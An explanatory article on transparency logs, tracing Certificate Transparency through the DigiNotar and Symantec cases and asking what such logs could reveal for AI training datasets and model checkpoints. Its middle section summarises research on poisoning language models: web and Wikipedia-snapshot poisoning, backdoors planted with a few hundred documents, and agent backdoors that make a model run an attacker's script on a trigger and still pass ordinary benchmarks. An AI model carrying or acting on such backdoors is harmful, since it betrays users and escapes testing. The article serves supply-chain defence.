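# Public transparency logs for training datasets and model checkpoints

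## What is a transparency log, and how did it catch bad web certificates?

A transparency log is a public record that its operator is meant to change only by adding entries at the end. If the operator removes or alters an earlier entry, outsiders can detect the change with a short calculation. *Certificate Transparency*, by the Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), specified the best-known version, which lists the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Other fields have since borrowed the design. *Transparency Logs*, a guide from Transparency.dev, an open-source project that writes software for such logs, mentions compiled programs and AI models.

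In a transparency log for AI, the entries would describe training datasets and model checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A model's publisher would log a short fingerprint of the file, and anyone who later downloaded the file could check it against the public record. Web certificates are the natural place to start because transparency logs have been used for them for more than a decade.

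### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits (32 bytes), and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, but that could change. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an explainer on log design, notes that the older function SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995 but was broken by 2017.

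As long as the hash function remains secure, a hash has two uses. Someone who gets a file's hash from a source they trust can download the file over an unreliable route and check that it matches. Publishing a hash in advance also commits the publisher to a particular file, because they cannot later pass off a different one as the file they promised.

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes, and changing one character of the message makes the check fail. The signer also can't easily disown the message later without claiming that someone stole the key.

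A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as google.com. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site presents its certificate and shows that it holds the matching private key. The signer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation responsible for checking that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain. Each browser maker keeps a list, called a root store, of the CAs it trusts.

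This system is weak because any CA on the list can generally vouch for any domain. A CA in the Netherlands can sign a certificate for google.com that Google never asked for, and browsers will accept it. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, say there are hundreds of root CAs and describe each as a single point of failure.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder took it over in the summer of 2011, and the security firm Fox-IT later investigated. According to its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June, reached the part of the network that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. It revoked the rogue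 certificates it knew about, hired outside investigators, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem.

It had missed at least one certificate, which covered every subdomain of google.com. Somebody was using it to intercept connections between Google and its users, and could read their traffic and collect their passwords. Browsers that received the certificate asked DigiNotar's status server whether it was still valid. The server recorded requests from 298,140 distinct internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the attack.

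The attack was discovered by luck. Tehran Bureau's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011) reports that a user of Google's Chrome browser saw a strange warning and posted about it on a Google message board. Recent versions of Chrome had an extra check that covered only Google's own sites, while Firefox and Internet Explorer had no similar check and showed no warning. Tori Egherman of the human-rights group Arseh Sevom pointed out that nobody would have known if the target had been Yahoo. Fox-IT found that someone at an address linked to the intruder had also been testing a rogue Yahoo certificate.

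DigiNotar's own records were little help in identifying the rogue certificates. The intruder had taken over all eight servers where the log files were generally kept, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so a log with no suspicious entries was not evidence that nothing had happened. The investigators listed 531 rogue certificates but had to call the list incomplete, because several servers held serial numbers that matched nothing in the official records. Because no one could tell which certificates were genuine, the only safe course was to revoke everything the affected CAs had issued and remove those CAs from the trust lists in browsers and other software.

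### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency puts the record somewhere the CA cannot reach. Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, sets out the process roughly as follows:

1. The CA draws up a precertificate, which has the details of the certificate it means to issue. (It also contains a deliberate flaw, so that no browser will accept it as the real thing.)
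2. The CA sends the precertificate to several public logs.
3. Each log returns a signed receipt, which the specification calls a signed certificate timestamp.
4. The CA puts the receipts inside the final certificate and gives it to the website.
5. When a browser loads the site, it looks for enough receipts from logs that it recognises. If there are too few, it shows an error page.

Meanwhile, domain owners, or companies they pay, search the logs for certificates that the owners never requested. This step catches rogue certificates, and the other five steps make it possible.

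The receipt is the log operator's promise to add the entry within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay, which Treitz and Künnemann give as typically up to 24 hours. The delay lets a CA get its receipt without waiting for the log to update. Before accepting a submission, the operator checks only that it has a chain of valid signatures leading back to a known CA. This keeps out spam and preserves the evidence of who signed what, so a CA cannot avoid blame by logging only part of the chain.

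Site owners and CAs comply because of step 5. Chrome first required receipts on 1 January 2015, only for "extended validation" certificates, a premium kind with stricter identity checks. It extended the requirement to most public certificates in 2018, according to Encryption Consulting's *What Certificate Transparency Is and Why It Matters*. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* now requires two receipts, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. At least two must come from logs with different operators, so a single dishonest operator is not enough to get an unlogged certificate accepted.

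Browsers regularly penalise careless CAs by showing the error page. In one week of late 2025, Ayer, whose company monitors the logs, found 16 CAs issuing certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Most had used logs that not every browser recognised yet. One, Cybertrust Japan, had left out a field when copying receipts into its certificates, which broke the signatures. A copy of Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs, so that people using old installations can still reach websites.

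For a long time, CAs could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking any rule, but it would not work in browsers. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required any CA that wants to stay on Chrome's list to enter every precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate.

Under these rules, if the DigiNotar intruder had issued the Google and Yahoo certificates without receipts, every browser that enforces the policy would have shown an error page. A certificate with receipts would have appeared in public logs, on machines that DigiNotar did not run, probably within a day. Google would then have seen the certificate issued in its name if it was monitoring the logs. But the attack would still have worked until Google noticed and the certificate was revoked.

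Laurie and colleagues write that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". None of the five steps checks that a domain's owner wanted the certificate, so a log will accept a fraudulent certificate as readily as an honest one if the signatures are in order. A receipt shows the browser that the owner has had, or will soon have, a chance to notice the certificate. The CA may not agree to revoke it, and the owner may not notice it in the first place. Rogue certificates for the address 1.1.1.1, for example, had been in public logs for months before they came to light in 2025.

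The browser also checks the signature on the receipt but not whether the entry ever reached the log. Treitz and Künnemann found no browser that checks the log, because doing so would be slow and would reveal which site the user is visiting. A log operator colluding with a CA could therefore sign a receipt and never add the entry. Google partly addresses this by collecting receipts from Chrome users who have opted in and looking up the entries itself. Treitz and Künnemann modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that automatically searches for attacks and proofs. They found that without Google's extra auditing, one can reliably identify who was responsible for a rogue certificate only if the log is honest.

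### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets people check the log without downloading all of it. This matters because the logs take in billions of certificates a year.

In a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, for example, the operator hashes each entry to get eight leaves. The operator then hashes the leaves in pairs and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains.

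```
                     root
                 /          \
             0–3              4–7
            /    \           /    \
         0–1     2–3      4–5     6–7
         / \     / \      / \     / \
        0   1   2   3    4   5   6   7
```

In symbols, with H for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes:

- leaf 5 = H(0x00 ‖ entry 5)
- node 4–5 = H(0x01 ‖ leaf 4 ‖ leaf 5)
- root = H(0x01 ‖ node 0–3 ‖ node 4–7)

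The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Without them, an attacker could present the two hashes under an inner node as an entry.

Each hash depends on everything below it, so the root hash fixes all eight entries and their order. The operator periodically signs a statement containing the log's size, its root hash and the time. Every later check relies on this statement, called the signed tree head.

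**Inclusion.** A user holds entry 5 and a signed tree head for size 8, and wants to know whether the entry is really in the log. The operator sends three hashes: leaf 4, node 6–7 and node 0–3. The user then works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 5 to get leaf 5.
2. Join leaf 4 and leaf 5, and hash, to get node 4–5.
3. Join that with node 6–7, and hash, to get node 4–7.
4. Join node 0–3 with that, and hash, to get the root.

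If the result equals the root in the signed tree head, entry 5 is in the tree. The user never sees the other seven entries and does not need to trust the three hashes. To pass off a false entry, the operator would have to find substitute hashes that led to the same root, which would mean finding two different inputs with the same hash.

**Consistency.** A user who saved the root when the log had six entries may want to check whether the operator has changed any of those entries since. The tree splits its entries at the largest power of two below the total, here four, so the old root was the hash of node 0–3 joined with node 4–5.

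The proof again consists of three hashes: node 4–5, node 6–7 and node 0–3. The user makes two calculations with them.

- Old root: join node 0–3 with node 4–5, and hash. The result must equal the root that the user kept.
- New root: join node 4–5 with node 6–7 and hash, to get node 4–7. Then join node 0–3 with node 4–7, and hash. The result must equal the root in the new signed tree head.

Both calculations use the same two values, node 0–3 and node 4–5. Suppose the operator has rewritten entry 2, which changes node 0–3. The first calculation fails if the operator sends the new value, and the second fails if the operator sends the old one. No value satisfies both unless the hash function is broken. Entries 6 and 7 can contain anything because they are the additions.

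An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, or log2(n) hashes for n entries (rounded up when n is not a power of two). Eight entries take 3 hashes, a million take 20, and a billion take 30. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries is 960 bytes, while a list of all the leaf hashes would be 32 gigabytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than an inclusion proof, or up to 992 bytes for a billion entries.

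### Who checks what

Several parties use these proofs, and they check different things.

| Role | What it does | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Log operator | Runs the log, issues receipts and signs tree heads | That a submitted certificate has valid signatures leading back to a known CA |
| Client (here, a browser) | Relies on the certificate | That the CA's signature is valid and that there are enough valid receipts; in some other systems, an inclusion proof too |
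| Monitor | Reads every new entry | That the entries reproduce the signed root, that the log has only grown, and that no entry is one the domain owner never requested |
| Witness | Countersigns tree heads | That each new tree head is consistent with the last one it countersigned |

A monitor does the most work because it has to download every entry in the log, even if it is watching only one domain. According to Transparency.dev, a log cannot prove that a search has returned all the matching entries, so a monitor that relied on the operator's search page could miss a certificate it was looking for. Laurie and colleagues describe a loop in which the monitor fetches the latest signed tree head, verifies its signature, downloads the new entries, recomputes the root or checks a consistency proof, and starts again.

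Browser makers also monitor the logs, mainly to check that operators run them properly rather than to find rogue certificates. Google's engineers run a monitor that tests whether each log is reachable, includes the certificates it should and has consistent trees. They aim to respond to problems within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*).

A witness checks only hashes and sizes, so it doesn't need to understand certificates. It is meant to make it hard for a log operator to keep a split view, showing one history to a victim and another to everyone else.

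Transparency.dev warns that people often run only some of these checks and believe they have verified the log. Software can test inclusion, growth and a common view, which all concern the operator's behaviour, but a log can pass all of these tests and still contain a false entry. For certificates, only the domain's owner can tell whether an entry is true, because only the owner knows which certificates they ordered.

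### Symantec, 2015–2018

The best evidence that the arrangement works is the fall of Symantec, which ran several well-known CA brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust.

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had found it through the logs. It appeared in two, one run by Google and one by DigiCert, a rival CA. It was an extended validation certificate, the only kind that Chrome then required CAs to log. Symantec said it came from an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google saw no reason to think that users had been at risk.

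Symantec then investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates for domains of five organisations without the owners' knowledge. One of the five was the browser maker Opera, whose security team heard about the opera.com certificates the following week, according to its post *Misissued certificates*. But Google found several more questionable certificates using the logs and "a few minutes of work", as Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. On 12 October, after a second audit, Symantec announced another 164 certificates across 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered.

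Symantec had undercounted its test certificates despite having full access to its own systems, and outsiders caught the error using a public list. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, reasoning that wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner. *CA/Symantec Issues*, a catalogue by Firefox maker Mozilla, dates the test certificates back to April 2009.

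The second round began on 19 January 2017. By Symantec's account, Andrew Ayer, then an independent researcher, posted an analysis of the public logs that identified roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, including Symantec. Many contained words such as "test". Investigators traced the problem to CrossCert, a Korean company that could issue certificates under Symantec's name, and confirmed 127 bad certificates from it, going back to January 2010. Symantec closed its whole partner programme and promised to recheck more than 10,000 CrossCert certificates, along with any whose validation proved deficient among the more than 20,000 from other partners.

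Anyone with a copy of the logs could check the certificates without special access or permission. Symantec had relied on yearly audits to oversee its partners, and Mozilla found serious gaps in them. CrossCert, one of the partners, had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until the investigation in 2017. Another partner had used an unlicensed auditor.

At the end of July 2017, browser makers agreed on a plan to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome then withdrew trust in three stages. Chrome 65 stopped trusting certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, stopped trusting those issued before June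 2016, and Chrome 70 began removing trust in the rest that October. Mozilla scheduled similar steps for Firefox.

The logs deserve only part of the credit for this. They twice provided the first evidence of a problem, along with a record that Symantec could not change while it was still working out what to admit. But Mozilla's catalogue also includes several failings that Symantec reported itself or that surfaced in audit papers, and Google cited a pattern over several years when it explained why it had lost confidence. The logs did not stop an attack, since these certificates seem to have come from carelessness and there is no sign that anyone used them against users. Browser makers imposed the punishment, because they could make a CA's certificates useless, and they took three years from the first discovery to the last step.

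## Which kinds of tampering would a log reveal?

A transparency log would reveal a change to a file if the publisher had already logged the file's hash. It would not reveal earlier tampering, such as an attacker adding harmful examples to a dataset, because the publisher would then log the hash of the poisoned dataset. Detection therefore depends on whether the attacker acts before or after the publisher computes the hash, and on whether the attacker can also add entries in the publisher's name.

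The table sorts the attacks by who tampers and when. It assumes that publishers log the hash of every dataset and checkpoint they release, and that users check the hashes of their downloads against the log. A hub is a site, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, that stores models and datasets for download.

| Tampering | What the log would hold | Who could notice | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
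| An outsider changes a web page after a dataset lists it | The hash of the original content | Anyone who downloads the page and checks it | Whether the change was hostile |
| An outsider plants text on the web before the dataset's makers collect it | The hash of the poisoned dataset | Nobody, from the log alone | The poison |
| Someone edits a finished dataset before training | The hash of the unedited dataset | Anyone who can hash the edited copy, often only the developer | The edit, from everyone else |
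| An insider interferes with training | The hash of the sabotaged checkpoint | Nobody, from the log alone | The sabotage |
| A hub or an account thief replaces a checkpoint | The original hash, and perhaps a new entry for the replacement | Users if there is no new entry, the publisher if there is | What the replacement does |
| Someone serves an altered copy to one target | The ordinary version, plus the altered one if the attacker logs it | The target if the copy is unlogged, readers of the log if it is logged | Who the target is |
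| An attacker uses a look-alike or recycled name | A valid entry for the attacker's model | The owner of the imitated name | That a user confused the two |
| A publisher misdescribes its own model | The hash and the false description | Someone with outside evidence | The truth |

### Web pages that change after a dataset lists them

Many image datasets contain no images. They are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites. But domain names lapse when nobody renews them, and the next buyer can put a different picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, worked out that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. (They called this split-view poisoning, which is unrelated to a log operator's split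 view.)

They also bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets to see whether anyone still used the lists. They returned an error for every image and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled a chosen picture 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none.

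The obvious defence is to publish a hash of each image next to its address. Six datasets did this after the warning, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released later in 2023 had no hashes.

The check also discards many usable images, because web images change for harmless reasons such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, although the search for attacks on that dataset had found only a domain squatter serving adverts.

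Hashes protect users only if the list of hashes is genuine. Someone who broke into the maintainer's site could give different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed making the lists public, as Certificate Transparency does for certificates, so that everyone could check that they had the same list.

### Poison that arrives before the hash

A log would not reveal tampering that happens before the dataset's makers take their copy, because there would be no mismatch to find. Wikipedia, a common source of training text, publishes a snapshot of its English edition twice a month. Carlini and colleagues could predict, usually to within about half an hour, when the snapshot would reach a given article. A vandal who edits the article just before then gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even after an editor removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues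 estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, ignoring defences such as blocking the vandal's address.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) later studied the rest of the web in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated planting comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection.

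An attacker may need only a few hundred documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of poisoned documents. These were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which in this case made the model write gibberish. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

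At Graf and colleagues' rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a dataset would require commenting on roughly 190,000 pages, which they think automated tools could do. The attack would probably be harder than this suggests, because Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments) and went straight into the training data, while the planted comments averaged under 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish but keeps about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose.

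Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, which act on a computer by issuing commands. On 92.7% of test prompts that mentioned a file path containing "anthropic", the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued a command to download and run the attacker's script in at least one of 32 attempts. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

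Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend when the poison was a bias towards one company over its rival. Clean fine-tuning removed more of that bias from larger models. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning data corrects a general bias but doesn't remove a backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger. All these models are much smaller than today's leading ones, and nobody has shown how far either trend continues.

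A log entry for any of these poisoned datasets would be accurate, since the poison is in the file that everyone downloads. The entry would help detect only later edits. If a company hired to prepare the data secretly added documents, for example, its copy would no longer match the logged hash. The developer could notice the mismatch, but outsiders normally never see the copy used for training.

### Sabotage during training

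In October 2024, news outlets reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of its models. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a documented case of a compromised training process. It also lists attacks on PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular software frameworks for training models. Some of these attacks went through other packages that the frameworks rely on.

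A log would not have stopped either kind of attack, because a developer who doesn't know about the sabotage logs the resulting checkpoint in good faith. But entries for the training code and for checkpoints saved during training could help investigators afterwards. Once other people had copied those entries, an insider could not rewrite them without being noticed, whereas DigiNotar's intruder could tamper with the company's own records.

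*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) goes further and proposes a signed record of every step from data to finished model, made with the help of protected hardware. It treats hubs and the cloud companies that run the training as possible attackers, because insiders at either could alter a model.

### Files swapped on a hub

In 2023, researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A token works like a password for software, so anyone holding one with the right permissions could upload a malicious model under the owner's name. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe this as a potential attack and do not report that anyone carried it out. Some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so a single leaked token could affect many of them.

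If a thief replaced a checkpoint that the publisher had logged, the first user to check the file's hash against the log would notice. The tampering is harder to detect if the thief can also make log entries. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could vouch for the publisher's identity when the publisher signs a model, since the publisher has to log in there anyway. But a thief with full control of the account could then sign and log the replacement, and so could a dishonest hub. Users' checks would pass, and the publisher would have to notice an entry it never made.

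Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attackers could also re-register abandoned Hugging Face account names and upload their own models at the old addresses. Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and thousands of open-source projects were exposed because they fetched models by name. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers took over the name of a deleted account whose model Google still listed as verified. They uploaded a replacement containing code that connected back to their servers, which gave them access to the environment running the model once Vertex AI deployed it.

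A model that has moved to a new account is also at risk. Hugging Face normally redirects the old address to the new one, but SC Media reports that the redirect stops if someone else registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same title. Users may not notice the change, because the old address keeps working.

A logged hash would protect a user who had recorded exactly which file they wanted. It would do little for software that downloads whatever file is currently at a given name, because a new owner of that name could legitimately log a new file. For the log to help, the software would have to detect that the signer had changed, which it could not do if the signer's identity were based only on the account name.

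Attackers have uploaded models to Hugging Face under names that imitate a reputable organisation or a well-known model such as Llama. The log would correctly list such a model under the impostor's name. The imitated company could search the log for similar names, but a user who had already picked the wrong model would see a successful check.

### What a log adds to a signature

If a hub alters a file but can't sign as the publisher, checking an ordinary signature already reveals the change. A log is useful when a signature is valid but should not have been made.

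A thief who steals the publisher's signing key can sign a malicious checkpoint and send it to a few victims. If their software checks only the signature, the publisher may never hear of it. If the software also rejects any checkpoint without an inclusion proof, the thief has to put the checkpoint in the log, where the publisher can see it.

The same requirement exposes a version made for one victim. A publisher under pressure, or a thief with its key, could sign two different files as version 2 and give one only to the target. Both signatures would be valid, and someone with one file would have no reason to suspect the other exists. But the log would contain two entries for version 2 with different hashes, which anyone could spot. Meiklejohn and colleagues list real attacks at several other stages but give no case of a model altered for a single target. The closest precedent is DigiNotar's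 rogue Google certificate, whose victims were mostly in Iran.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the only entry for that version. If an attacker logs an altered file as a second entry for the same version, the target's software will accept the file unless it also checks for other entries. Without that check, the attack works until somebody reads the log and notices both entries, which is possible only if the operator shows everyone the same log. Meiklejohn and colleagues' claim that logging lets users be sure they are "seeing the same version as everyone else" is therefore a little too strong.

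### A verified hash does not make a model safe

So far the tampering has been with someone else's work, but the publisher may also be dishonest. Spoczynski and colleagues warn that publishers may misstate what went into a model, for instance to get around regulation. Researchers have also found more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face. If the uploader logs a model containing malware, the entry is authentic, so the uploader, the only party who could recognise a forged entry, has nothing to report.

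The main objection is that a hash identifies a model but doesn't show how it behaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI could serve each other, lists "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" among common misconceptions. The survey is discussing blockchains, but the argument applies to any public log. Users could download the logged file, but even with the weights they would have no generally effective way to find a backdoor.

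Hu and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary testing would do little to reveal poisoning. Their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Without the trigger, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks. An honest publisher could test such a model, find nothing wrong and log it.

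Defenders of logs concede most of this. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that users can't learn from a signature alone what a model does or how its publisher made it. They also worry that such measures could become "a check-box exercise that provides a false sense of transparency". Allen and colleagues accept in turn that published hashes let users confirm they have an authentic, unmodified model.

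The objection shows that a logged model may still be unsafe, but users can tell which model they have, and safety work often depends on knowing that. If an outside laboratory tests a checkpoint and publishes its hash with the results, the model's publisher can't pass off a different file as the tested one. And if someone discovers a backdoor a year later, users can check whether they have the affected checkpoint, even if the publisher has since replaced it on the hub.

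## How is a model checkpoint entered in a log?

The main tool for logging checkpoints is model-signing, which Meiklejohn and colleagues made by adapting Sigstore to models. Version 1.0 came out in April 2025. Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign software and record the signatures in public. Meiklejohn and colleagues trace it to the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, much as Certificate Transparency goes back to DigiNotar. Model-signing uses two Sigstore services: Fulcio, a certificate authority for people and programs that sign files, and Rekor, a transparency log.

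### From login to log entry

A publisher with a finished checkpoint in a folder runs one command, which starts the following steps:

1. The tool hashes every file in the folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The provider returns an identity token, a signed message confirming which account logged in.
3. The tool generates a temporary pair of keys in the computer's memory. The private key never reaches the disk.
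4. The tool sends Fulcio the token and the public key, plus a signature proving that it holds the private key. Fulcio returns a certificate that ties the key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes.
5. The tool signs the manifest. After that, nobody needs the private key again.
6. The tool sends Rekor the signature and certificate, along with the manifest or a hash of it. Rekor adds an entry and returns an inclusion proof.
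7. The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in a small file, model.sig, which the publisher uploads with the model.

Hashing the largest models takes more than ten minutes, so a certificate requested beforehand would expire too soon.

To check a download, a user gives the tool the folder, the model.sig file and the identity they expect the signer to have. The tool hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the inclusion proof. A signed timestamp shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid, so the tool can still accept the signature years later. The user can do all this offline, because model.sig contains the proof and the tool already has Sigstore's public keys. In a worked example in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), one of IBM's Granite models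 passed the check, then failed it after someone deleted the configuration file.

A thief gains little from stealing a temporary key that is useful for only ten minutes, but a thief who takes over the publisher's login can get a new certificate at any time. Fulcio therefore enters every certificate in its own log, where publishers can look for certificates they never requested. Sigstore's *Security model* leaves this check to the publishers and warns that misbehaviour by Fulcio or Rekor might go unnoticed if no third party monitors the logs.

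Rekor never receives the model. According to Sigstore's *rekor evolution*, the newest version of Rekor lets the signing software send a hash instead of the whole signed statement. Anyone reading such an entry can see which account signed something, but not the model's name or version. A publisher could still spot an entry under its account that it didn't make. An outsider would need both model.sig files to tell whether two entries were for the same version of a model.

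### How a folder becomes one hash

A checkpoint is usually a folder that holds configuration files, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model reads), and the weights, which may fill dozens of files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine files from different versions and every signature would still be valid. A single signature over the manifest prevents this.

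The tool lists the files alphabetically by full path so that every computer produces the same list. Hashing that list gives one hash for the whole folder. This hash changes if anyone edits a listed file, so correcting a typo in the documentation requires a new signature even when the weights stay the same. The manifest also keeps each file's hash, which helps users who need only some of the files, for example when a hub offers the same model in several formats.

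Large files need one more step. SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, and each stage needs the result of the one before, so only one processor core can work on a file at a time. The tool can instead cut a file into chunks, 1 GB each by default, and hash many at once. It then hashes the list of results. For chunks C₁ to Cₙ:

file hash = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

This value differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash and depends on the chunk size, so the publisher and the user must cut the file in the same way. To ensure this, the tool detects the publisher's settings when it checks a signature.

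### How long it takes

Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory, and averaged five runs for each model. The sizes include every file in the model's repository.

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| gemma-7b | 47.7 | 1.73 | 2.23 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 262.9 | 167 | 168 |
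| falcon-180B | 334.4 | 266 | 267 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1,941 |

Hashing takes most of the time because the computer has to read every byte of the model. The signature covers only the short manifest, so signing takes about the same time for any model. It added less than a second in every case, most of it spent waiting for Rekor.

Llama-3.1-70B is 5.5 times the size of gemma-7b but took 97 times as long to hash. Linux keeps recently read files in memory when they fit, but the three largest models in the table did not fit in the machine's 240 GB, so it had to read them from disk. The small models would take longer than the table shows on a computer reading their files from disk for the first time. Since the disk is the bottleneck, Meiklejohn and colleagues expect other hash functions to perform similarly.

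Hashing adds a modest amount of time for a publisher. A single 1 TB file took 4,151 seconds to save and 800 seconds to hash, so hashing added 19%. Users took about 6 milliseconds to check the signature and proof, but they also have to hash the model again. A full check of Llama-3.1-405B would take about half an hour on the same machine, and a company that loads the model on many servers might have to repeat the check on each one.

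*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving the hashing to the GPUs that run the models and rehashing only the parts that have changed. This should help most when the weights are already in GPU memory, since faster hashing does not speed up reading them from disk.

### Who signs models, and who logs them

Signing a model does not necessarily put it in a log. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the file format that the tool uses. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, published the format as a standard in June 2025. A publisher can sign a model in this format with Sigstore, a company certificate or a bare key, but the last two methods don't require a log entry.

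NVIDIA, the largest known adopter, has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs with its own private key, and users check the signature against a certificate they download from NVIDIA. The process doesn't use a log, so a second version signed with a stolen key would leave no public record.

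OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, which Google owns, signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and Sigstore's log records every signing. Publishers don't have to do anything new, but Kaggle both vouches for their identity and stores their files.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies which found that fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. The Python Package Index, the main source of add-on software for Python, dropped support for the same kind of signature in 2023. Few developers had used it, and many of the signatures were impossible to verify. In 2025, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposed Hugging Face as a hub that could build in the new tool.

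Google helped write the tool and recommends Sigstore as the default way to sign models. The launch announcement contained no commitment to sign Google's own models.

Adoption by late 2026 was therefore real but narrow. It would be misleading to set NVIDIA's 100% beside Hugging Face's 2%, because NVIDIA's figure covers one company's own models and Hugging Face's covers a hub that anyone can upload to. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) also cites NVIDIA as its example of a publisher that signs, and reports that checking signatures on download is still a manual step. (Some software can refuse unsigned models, but its users have to turn that on.)

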